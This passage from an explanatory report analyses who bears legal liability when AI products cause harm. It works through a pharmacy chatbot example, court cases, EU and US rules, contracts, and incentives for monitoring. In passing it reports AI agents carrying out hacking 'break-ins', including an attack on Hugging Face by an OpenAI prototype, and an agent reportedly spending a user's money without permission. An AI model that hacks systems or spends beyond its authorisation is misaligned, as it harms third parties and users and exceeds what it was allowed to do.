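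The rule protects companies that sell general-purpose parts. A valve maker, for example, doesn't answer for a boiler whose designer chose the wrong valve. The laboratory will compare its model to the valve. It sold a system that answers questions on any subject and warned against relying on it for medical decisions. The firm chose to build a medicines adviser without a fixed check on drug pairs.

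The customer has two replies. The model itself may have been defective, for example if the update made it ignore the firm's instruction to consult the interaction database before answering. That fault would affect every product that gives the model instructions. Or the laboratory's engineers may have helped the firm choose settings and write instructions, as developers sometimes do for important customers. The second reply fails if the firm simply signed up online.

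A court applied the rule to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to its characters. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on the underlying technology before leaving to start the company. In an order of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

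The judge also let the claim against Google continue, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. That relationship is much closer than one between a laboratory and a software firm that buys access on standard terms. The order decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, so no jury heard the evidence. The ruling also came from a single trial court applying Florida law and doesn't bind other courts.

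The distinction between an app's defects and the ideas in it affects how the pharmacy's customer frames her claim. If she complains that the assistant expressed a wrong opinion, the companies will say that she is suing over speech. Her lawyer would do better to argue that the firm designed the assistant without a safeguard to stop it from answering when the database reported a drug interaction.

### One company in every role

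The other prominent cases are simpler in that a single company trained the model, built the product and offered it to the public. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German court's June 2026 ruling that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Google argued that users could check for themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities."

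If other courts agree, a warning about AI mistakes under the pharmacy's chat window would give the pharmacy little protection. But the ruling concerned whether the words were Google's own. It didn't settle whose words they are when a laboratory's model produces them under a software firm's instructions on a pharmacy's website.

Schneier, a security technologist, suggests that the ruling could be devastating for the feature. Using an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year, he estimates that it produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. He also accepts that most errors do no harm.

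In the United States, Google or OpenAI might try to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish through them. That protection is a better fit for a search engine that lists other people's pages than for one that writes its own answers. Schneier compares AI summaries to newspaper articles, whose publishers are responsible for what they print.

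In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use. Judges have since coordinated a group of claims there as *In re ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which were still pending in November 2026. The cases may show whether a jury considers a chatbot's design defective, and how much the user's own conduct reduces what a company owes.

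Two other suits concern AI agents and the safety of OpenAI's products generally. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws after the break-ins of 2026. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, and asked for an injunction that would, among other things, stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails." OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit, citing its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model. Both suits aim mainly to change OpenAI's conduct, so they would do little to help injured people pay their medical bills.

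### Europe's new product rules

European law gives the customer a clearer way to claim compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that didn't mention software. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. The customer has to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

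Under the directive, information is also not a product, and the software firm could try to use this in its defence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had a toxic skin reaction after following its health column, which gave the treatment time for a grated horseradish poultice in hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product. The better argument seems to be that the assistant is different, since the software composes each answer as it runs, and the directive covers software because running it can cause damage. Courts have yet to rule on this argument.

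#### Updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control. A product stays within its control for as long as it can supply updates, and updates from a third party count if the manufacturer authorised or consented to them. The software firm chose to build on the laboratory's model and to accept its updates, so it probably can't escape liability because the laboratory introduced the fault on 1 March. The firm would also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the assistant safe.

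#### Evidence

The customer starts with a screenshot and a hospital letter, while the companies have the version records, test results and transcripts. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

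The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The firm can rebut each presumption, but it has the burden of doing so, and an incomplete log would therefore hurt it more than her.

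#### Shared liability

The firm is liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, and the laboratory is liable if its model was a defective component. If both are liable, she can collect the whole sum from either of them. The laboratory can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the firm's instructions to the laboratory. This resembles the American rule, but she can sue the firm however that dispute ends.

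The pharmacy is usually only a distributor. It becomes liable if it fails to name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of her asking. If it sells the assistant under its own brand, the law treats it as the manufacturer. Many chains will want their own logo on the chat window and may not realise that this would make them liable as manufacturers.

If the firm had built the assistant on a free model that someone released outside any commercial activity, the firm alone would answer for the model's defects. The directive exempts such releases to protect research. Developers and claimants could disagree about whether a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

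### Dates and gaps

The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An assistant that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it, when it counts as a new product. A software update can be such a modification, so a change of model in March 2027 might bring the assistant under the new rules. The firm would have reason to call the update minor, and the customer to call it major.

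EU countries must write a directive into national law before an injured person can rely on it against a company. Their deadline is also 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament. In any country that is late, courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't impose the directive itself on a private firm. The customer's rights could therefore depend for a while on where she lives. Britain, which has left the EU, still applies a 1987 act that doesn't mention software.

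Only people can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which other laws may cover. According to ARI's policy report *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. A European who lost money that way would have to rely on contract or negligence law. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive either, because it is a company and because OpenAI had never put the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on the market.

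In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have filled part of the gap. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

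The agent break-ins have revived the subject. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law. He said they worry that people and businesses are not fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The act can lead to fines and orders, which do more to prevent harm than to cover victims' losses.

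### When a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act allocates duties to regulators, and Article 25 decides who has them when several companies have worked on a high-risk system. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

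A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the pharmacy assistant counts as a high-risk medical device and the pharmacy sells it under its own brand, the pharmacy could take over the provider's duties, including monitoring. Contracts can divide those duties differently when a system is rebranded.

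The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate. Under the July 2026 amendments, this can include sharing technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. A provider can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Separately, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model or tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The software firm could use that rule to demand notice of model updates.

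Read literally, the phrase "other third-party" might even make the laboratory the provider if its update changed a high-risk assistant enough. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, in June 2026 officials were still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

A different test applies to the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a firm that retrains a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining on a few thousand pharmacists' answers would take a tiny fraction of that, so the laboratory would keep its duties for the model.

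Article 25 can affect a claim for compensation, though it doesn't award any itself. If a company that has become the provider neglects the act's safety rules, an injured customer can more easily get a court to presume a defect.

### Contracts that send the bill downstream

The companies can largely decide among themselves who bears the cost. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Suppliers also commonly limit what they will pay, often to a year's fees, and require business customers to reimburse them if someone sues over a product built on the model.

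Suppose the faulty update injures 50 of the pharmacy's customers and the software firm pays each of them $40,000, or $2 million in total. A typical contract caps what the firm can recover from the laboratory at the fees it paid in the past year, here $60,000, or 3% of its loss. If some of the customers sued the laboratory directly and won, a reimbursement clause could require the firm to pay those damages too.

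These contract terms don't bind a customer who never agreed to them, and under the EU directive no contract can reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The terms do determine which company bears the loss. If the software firm goes bankrupt, they can also determine whether injured people are compensated, unless the law lets those people claim from the laboratory.

The laboratory has a reasonable argument for its terms when they cover risks the software firm can control. The laboratory may charge a fraction of a cent for an answer and can't price in the risk of every use its customers might think of, while the firm knows that it is selling medical advice, can add a drug check and can buy insurance. That argument doesn't justify making the firm pay for a fault that the laboratory introduced without notice, and a small firm has no chance of negotiating a different clause.

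American proposals would restrict contract terms that limit liability between AI developers and deployers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers. Its Section 201 would bar courts from enforcing a clause between a developer and a deployer that unreasonably limits liability under the act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 has a similar rule and would also hold developer and deployer jointly liable where both contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

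### The bills of 2026

| Proposal | Status | Who would answer | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Announced 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Draft released 7 October 2026 | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to others |
| A5607 (New Jersey) | In committee on 17 November 2026 | Anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot | Any injury to a user from using the chatbot |

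Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act after the summer's break-ins. The main federal computer-crime law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. Under the bill, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer that knew or had reason to know its agent could hack would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The test for developers is close to negligence. It would fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability at the time, but it would not help the pharmacy's customer.

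Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). At the time of the report, Trahan had released a draft but had not yet introduced a bill. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be introduced again.

New Jersey's bill A5607 goes furthest. It would make a chatbot a product and its provider liable for any injury to a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. New Jersey law already imposes strict liability, but only for defective products, and it gives manufacturers defences such as the lack of a practical safer design. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the bill doesn't make clear whether a claimant would still have to prove a defect or whether those defences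 would survive. Without the defect requirement or the defences, the customer would have to prove only that using the assistant caused her bleed.

The bill's definition of a provider covers a pharmacy that puts someone else's chatbot on its website. It less clearly covers the laboratory that made the model but not the assistant. The bill also protects only "a user", so if a father asks the chatbot about his daughter's dose and she falls ill, a court might have to decide whether she has a claim.

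Supporters include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that helped write the model bill behind A5607. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm, said customers don't care whether bad advice came from a person or a model, only who is responsible. *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* (Landes) relays remarks from the ABA Journal in which the lawyer Scott Christie warned that strict liability combined with damages of $5,000 per violation could cost companies "perhaps millions of dollars per lawsuit". The $5,000 minimum applies to violations of the bill's privacy and operational rules, such as its monthly risk assessment requirement, so an injury claim wouldn't automatically carry it. Companies could also challenge the product-liability clause as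 a restriction on speech.

### Where should liability fall?

The first argument for placing liability on the laboratory is that it can fix a fault at its source. If it corrects its model's handling of warfarin, the correction reaches every product built on that model, while a hundred software firms would each have to add their own check. The laboratory also usually has more money to pay claims, and it alone decides when the model changes.

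On the other hand, the laboratory may never see the pharmacy's conversations and doesn't know what instructions the model was given. If it had to answer for every use, it might forbid medical products or charge all its customers for the risks of a few. A developer that publishes its model's weights has even less control over what people do with them.

The RISE Act of 2025, a US Senate bill whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, would move liability in the opposite direction. It would give developers immunity, under certain conditions, when a qualified professional uses AI in serving a client. Holding a pharmacist responsible is reasonable if they can check the assistant's draft and catch its mistakes, but the case is weaker if they can't see how the AI reached its answer or have only ten seconds to read it. On the pharmacy's website, no trained person checks the assistant's answers before customers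 see them.

Schneier argues that the company deploying the AI should be liable. A company that hired people to write its summaries would answer for their mistakes, so it shouldn't escape liability by using software instead. The deployer also chose to offer the service, profits from it and is the one company the customer can identify. New York's proposed Assembly Bill 222A takes this approach for businesses that use chatbots in place of staff. It would let a business avoid liability by correcting the misinformation and repairing the harm within 30 days, according to Shore News Network's *New York wants to hold chat bot companies liable for bad information*. That remedy works for a wrongly priced ticket but poorly for a stomach bleed. Placing all liability on the deployer would also make the pharmacy pay for harm caused by a change it couldn't detect.

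There is a good case for making the software firm the main defendant, because it wrote the instructions, chose the safeguards and holds the transcripts. But the damages from one bad update could bankrupt a firm with 20 employees.

Joint liability lets an injured person collect her full damages even if one company is bankrupt and she lacks the evidence to show which company was most at fault. Suppose a court sets her damages at $100,000 and blames the firm for 50%, the laboratory for 40% and the pharmacy for 10%, and the firm is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, as in many American states, she receives $50,000. With joint liability she receives the full $100,000. If the two solvent companies divide the bankrupt firm's share in proportion to their own, the laboratory pays $80,000 and the pharmacy $20,000.

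The fairest of these arrangements is joint liability towards the injured person, with the companies then dividing the cost according to who controlled the fault. The pharmacy can fairly object that it pays twice its share because its supplier failed, but otherwise the loss would fall on the customer, who had no part in choosing the supplier and no way to check it. The EU has chosen something close to this arrangement for manufacturers and their component suppliers. It works as intended only if the contracts between the companies don't undo the division. The EU directive protects the injured person from such clauses but leaves most of what the companies agree among themselves to national law, so a software firm with no bargaining power can still end up paying for the laboratory's mistake.

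## Does liability make companies monitor, or avoid looking?

Joint liability would settle who pays the customer who had a stomach bleed, and it might also change what the companies do before anyone gets hurt. A software firm that expects to pay for its assistant's mistakes has a reason to look for them, but a customer's lawyer can use whatever it finds.

### Why liability can encourage monitoring

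In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the pharmacy assistant, the cheapest avoider is probably the software firm, which already has the transcripts and can pay a pharmacist to read a sample. Customers could protect themselves only by checking every answer with someone else.

American courts can also treat a failure to monitor as careless in itself. In 1928 the crews of two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held that a careful owner would have done so. By the same reasoning, the software firm couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors don't grade their assistants' answers either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper that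 proposes compulsory documentation and audits for leading developers, argues that even voluntary frameworks such as NIST's may carry legal weight, because negligence depends on reasonable practice.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create strict liability. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the blame with someone else. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, showing reasonable care may now require test records, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight that many organisations don't keep. Good monitoring would therefore give a company evidence for its defence.

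### Why not looking can pay

The same logs can also damage the firm's defence. If they show that the firm found missed warfarin warnings in March and did nothing until May, a jury will learn that it knew about the problem. Knowingly ignoring a serious risk can lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that companies with risky products often have reason not to test them, and not to investigate further once they find a problem. Much of this reluctance comes from fear of bad publicity, and the threat of lawsuits adds to it. He thinks the effect may be stronger in AI. Regulators can demand tests and reports from makers of cars and chemicals, while AI developers face no comparable requirements, even though society relies on them to discover dangers that nobody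 yet understands well.

The way a developer releases a model also affects what victims can prove. If hackers use a model through the developer's own service, the service's logs may identify them. If they download the weights, a victim may never learn which model they used. The developer therefore has some reason to release the weights, although a jury might consider that choice careless.

American evidence rules protect repairs better than they protect investigations. In federal courts, a customer generally can't use a later fix to prove that a company was at fault, because allowing that would discourage fixes. But many courts admit the internal tests and inquiries that led to the fix as evidence.

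General Motors' faulty ignition switches could cut a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. Staff knew of problems with the switches in the early 2000s, but the company didn't start recalling the cars until February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's own inquiry found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. But a lawsuit also helped to expose the defect. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a 2010 crash, found that the switch had changed without getting a new part number.

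Computer security is a closer comparison. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that lawyers often direct investigations of data breaches so that the findings stay confidential. Some tell investigators not to write down recommendations, or not to write a report at all. That may protect the company in court, but it makes the next breach harder to prevent.

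### One firm under six rules

Suppose the software firm can monitor its assistant for $100,000 a year. Without monitoring, the assistant's mistakes cost customers $300,000 a year. Monitoring catches faults sooner and cuts those losses to $120,000. It is worthwhile because it saves customers $180,000, more than it costs the firm.

The firm, however, considers only what it will have to pay. Suppose that under negligence customers recover 20% of their losses if the firm has no records, and 60% if they can use its logs against it. Not monitoring then costs the firm 20% of $300,000, or $60,000. Monitoring costs $100,000 plus 60% of $120,000, or $172,000 in all. The same calculation under other rules gives these results:

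| Rule | Cost if the firm doesn't monitor | Cost if it monitors | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with logs as evidence | $60,000 | $172,000 | Don't monitor |
| Strict liability, every customer can prove her case | $300,000 | $220,000 | Monitor |
| Strict liability, customers recover 30% without logs and 90% with them | $90,000 | $208,000 | Don't monitor |
| Negligence plus a duty to monitor | $210,000 | $172,000 | Monitor |
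| Negligence, but customers can't use logs of problems the firm reported | $60,000 | $124,000 | Don't monitor |
| Duty to monitor and protection for reported problems | $210,000 | $124,000 | Monitor |

Breaching the duty to monitor carries a $500,000 fine, and the regulator has a 30% chance of noticing a breach, so the duty adds $150,000 to the expected cost of not monitoring. With protection for reported problems, customers recover only 20% of their losses, even if the firm has logs.

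Strict liability works only if customers can prove the defect and its link to their injury without the firm's help. Ramakrishnan also calls it at most a partial solution, partly because evidence of guilt would still expose a company to punitive damages.

Legal protection for reported problems makes monitoring cheaper, but the monitoring firm still has to pay for it. The protection also cuts what the firm pays customers from $72,000 to $24,000. A legislature could limit customers' loss by protecting firms that report promptly from punitive damages while letting customers use the logs to claim compensation.

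The result under negligence depends on how courts treat a company that never monitored its system. If its customers recovered more than about 57% of their $300,000 in losses, or about $172,000, monitoring would become the cheaper choice. Courts could move toward that level of recovery by following the tugboat case. Under a separate proposal by Ramakrishnan, a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, would be enough to put a negligence case before a jury without further proof of carelessness. The company would then gain less by having no records.

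None of these rules works well for harm so large that it would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk, while comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% risk. Since the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, basic precautions are cheaper for it under strict liability, with an expected cost of $60 million against $205 million. If it had to bear the whole loss, the figures would be about $2 billion and $400 million, and it would choose the comprehensive precautions. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence here because a developer that takes every reasonable precaution has a chance of owing nothing. He accepts that the problem would remain severe, and adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might take even greater risks to earn enough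 to cover it.

### Do companies report more when the law protects them?

Americans for Responsible Innovation describes three approaches to harm caused by AI agents: liability that deters companies, immunity that encourages them to be open about their practices, and no-fault funds that pay victims quickly. In *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, the Center for Humane Technology favours a middle course of limited protection from liability within a clear legal framework. The Center expects this to encourage safety measures sooner than waiting for courts to settle the law would.

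Aviation offers some evidence that legal protection increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for aviation staff and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law protected individual employees, and a company worried about lawsuits may behave differently from a controller worried about her job.

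The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors in 2001 and offering compensation for them. A 2010 study found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. This suggests that openness doesn't have to increase an organisation's legal costs, even without immunity. But the study compared a single hospital system before and after the change, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The effect of liability on reporting is hard to isolate in medicine, cars or aviation, because regulators in all three also require reports.

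Ramakrishnan suggests penalising ignorance instead. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. A similar penalty would apply if it had not regularly hired independent evaluators, and its directors could personally owe compensation after a catastrophe. These proposals address the weakness of ordinary negligence in the example above, since a firm would no longer be better off without records. They still depend on somebody first tracing an injury to the developer.

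### Duties after sale

American law already requires manufacturers to keep some watch on a product after its sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors*, decided in 1959, General Motors had learned that some 1953 Buicks had defective brakes. It told dealers to repair the cars when owners brought them in, but it didn't warn the owners. A mechanic lost a leg when a colleague drove one of the cars into him. Michigan's highest court held that the company should have warned the owners as soon as it knew of the defect.

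Many American courts now follow a rule that the American Law Institute published in 1998, though states differ. A seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know of the danger;
- it has an effective way to reach them;
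- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost of a warning.

AI products meet these conditions more easily than most products. The software firm can message everyone who asked its assistant about warfarin since the March update, as long as it still has their conversations and contact details, whereas a car maker may struggle to find the third owner of an old Buick. The firm can also repair every copy of its product at once. The laboratory, however, would probably have to warn the firm instead of the firm's customers.

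The phrase "reasonably should know" doesn't create a general duty to look for problems. According to the institute's commentary, constant monitoring is too much to expect of most sellers, but makers of prescription drugs and medical devices must keep testing and watching for risks. If a court classed the pharmacy assistant with those products, its maker would have a much stronger duty to monitor it. American sellers also rarely have to recall a product unless a regulator orders it.

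German law goes further. In two 1981 cases about fungicides that had stopped working against apple scab, the Federal Court of Justice held that manufacturers must observe how their products perform in use. They must collect and assess complaints, and also look for information themselves, for example in scientific publications. If they find a danger, they must respond, usually with a warning. In 1986 the court extended the duty to other companies' accessories, in a case about a fatal crash on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another manufacturer's handlebar fairing.

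By analogy, an AI lab selling in Germany might have to watch for dangers when its model runs with widely used tools from other companies. The German duty depends on fault, so a manufacturer owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. But a company can't meet the duty by waiting for complaints.

### Hilbert's fifth layer

Hilbert's PNAS article *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats care after deployment as a distinct part of responsibility for AI. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that human choices shape an AI system at five layers, numbered 0 to 4: the objective it learns to pursue, its training, its deployment, the user's request, and the care people take once it is in use.

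At each layer, a court would ask whether it can attribute the intention behind a choice to a particular party, whether the choice caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame that party should bear. The more specific a party's intention, the greater its responsibility. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its maker sets the odds but doesn't choose any particular roll, and is responsible for the rare results it knew or should have known about. By that reasoning, a firm that measures 20 harmful answers in 100,000 and keeps the assistant running has accepted a known risk.

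The fifth layer addresses a gap in product liability, which traditionally depends on whether a product was defective when sold. Hilbert wants the law to specify who must monitor a system after deployment and respond to failures. He draws partly on a 2014 American case, which held that parents have a continuing duty to supervise a child once they learn of the child's harmful conduct online. If a company's duty likewise began only when it learned of a problem, the company would have another reason not to look. Hilbert's "should have known" test partly prevents this.

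The paper is less clear about which company has the duty. Its summary table assigns the fifth layer to users, consumers and operators, not developers. But according to the text, developers who learn about their systems by releasing them need a strong duty of care afterwards, with quick compensation for those harmed. Both a developer and an injured customer could therefore cite the paper in a dispute. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media algorithms.

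### Certification as a defence

A company might agree to more checks if passing them helped it in court. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored California's SB 813, which was based on that idea. Under an early version of the bill, private bodies would certify AI systems, and certification could create a legal presumption in a developer's favour, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

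The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers much less. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". Companies don't have to hire one of these auditors. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

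A certified developer gets no immunity and no presumption that it took reasonable care. It could probably have told a jury about its audit even without the new law. Skipping an audit or falling short of a standard doesn't automatically make a company liable either. The audits defined in the law cover the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they may reveal little about how often an assistant misses warfarin.

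An earlier draft of SB 813 gave more attention to released products. Its criteria covered whether a system had kept its risk at an appropriate level and whether it needed continuing monitoring or periodic reassessment, according to a July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The enacted text still refers to systems "in operation" but omits those criteria. Newsom signed AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, on the same day, CIO Dive reports.

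A stronger legal defence would give companies a better reason to let outsiders evaluate their systems, but it would also deprive some injured people of compensation. If the defence depended on a one-off certificate, it would reward a company that passed a test and then stopped monitoring, even though a certificate issued in January is weak evidence about an assistant whose model changes in March. A defence could encourage continuous evaluation if it lasted only while the company kept measuring, acted on the results and reported serious problems.

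### Insurance

Insurers can reward monitoring with lower premiums. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance for AI errors backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported that a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Settling such a claim requires a baseline and repeated measurements of accuracy.

Other insurers have moved towards excluding AI. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley approached American regulators about exclusions in late 2025, the Financial Times reported, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a small software firm's insurer adopts one, the firm's ordinary business policy may not cover its AI assistant's mistakes. The firm would then have more reason to prevent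 them, but it might go bankrupt before paying the people it had hurt.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to monitor. If the premium doesn't depend on how carefully a firm behaves, the firm pays for its monitoring while the insurer receives most of the savings. Policies commonly exclude problems that the firm knew about before cover began, so a firm that searches its records just before renewal may lose cover for whatever it finds. An insurer could avoid this by guaranteeing renewal to firms that report faults promptly.

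Pooled funds can compensate people who can't identify the company responsible for their injury. Hilbert cites the American vaccine compensation programme, which relies on a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements that don't determine whether a vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on AI products would help customers who lack evidence, but it would encourage monitoring only if companies with better safety records paid less.

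### Late verdicts and hindsight

Courts usually decide such cases years after the harm. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's case against Character Technologies settled almost two years later without a trial. By the time a jury heard the pharmacy customer's case, the laboratory might have replaced its model several times. Meanwhile, Hilbert estimates from OpenAI's figures that more than 2 million ChatGPT messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania. He proposes a specialised agency that could require approval for the riskiest systems before release.

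Repeated tests by outsiders can reveal a decline between models much sooner than a lawsuit would. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark that scored OpenAI's models on avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation. GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4, released about three months after GPT-5.2, scored 77%.

Companies sometimes change their products before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and Character.AI announced that October that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Press coverage and pressure from politicians probably contributed, so the effect of the lawsuits alone is unclear.

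Juries also judge a decision after learning how it turned out. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch for floods at a drawbridge. Of those who judged the risk in advance, 24% would have paid. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city was negligent for not paying. Jurors could judge a software firm the same way if it reasonably accepted a small risk and a customer was then injured.

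The firm's best protection is a dated record of the risks it knew about, the limits it set and its reasons for them. The record can't guarantee a fair hearing, but without it the jury can judge the firm only by the injury and the lawyers' competing accounts. The risk of being judged in hindsight can therefore be a reason to monitor, provided the firm acts on what it finds, because a record of a limit it ignored would hurt it more in court than having no records.
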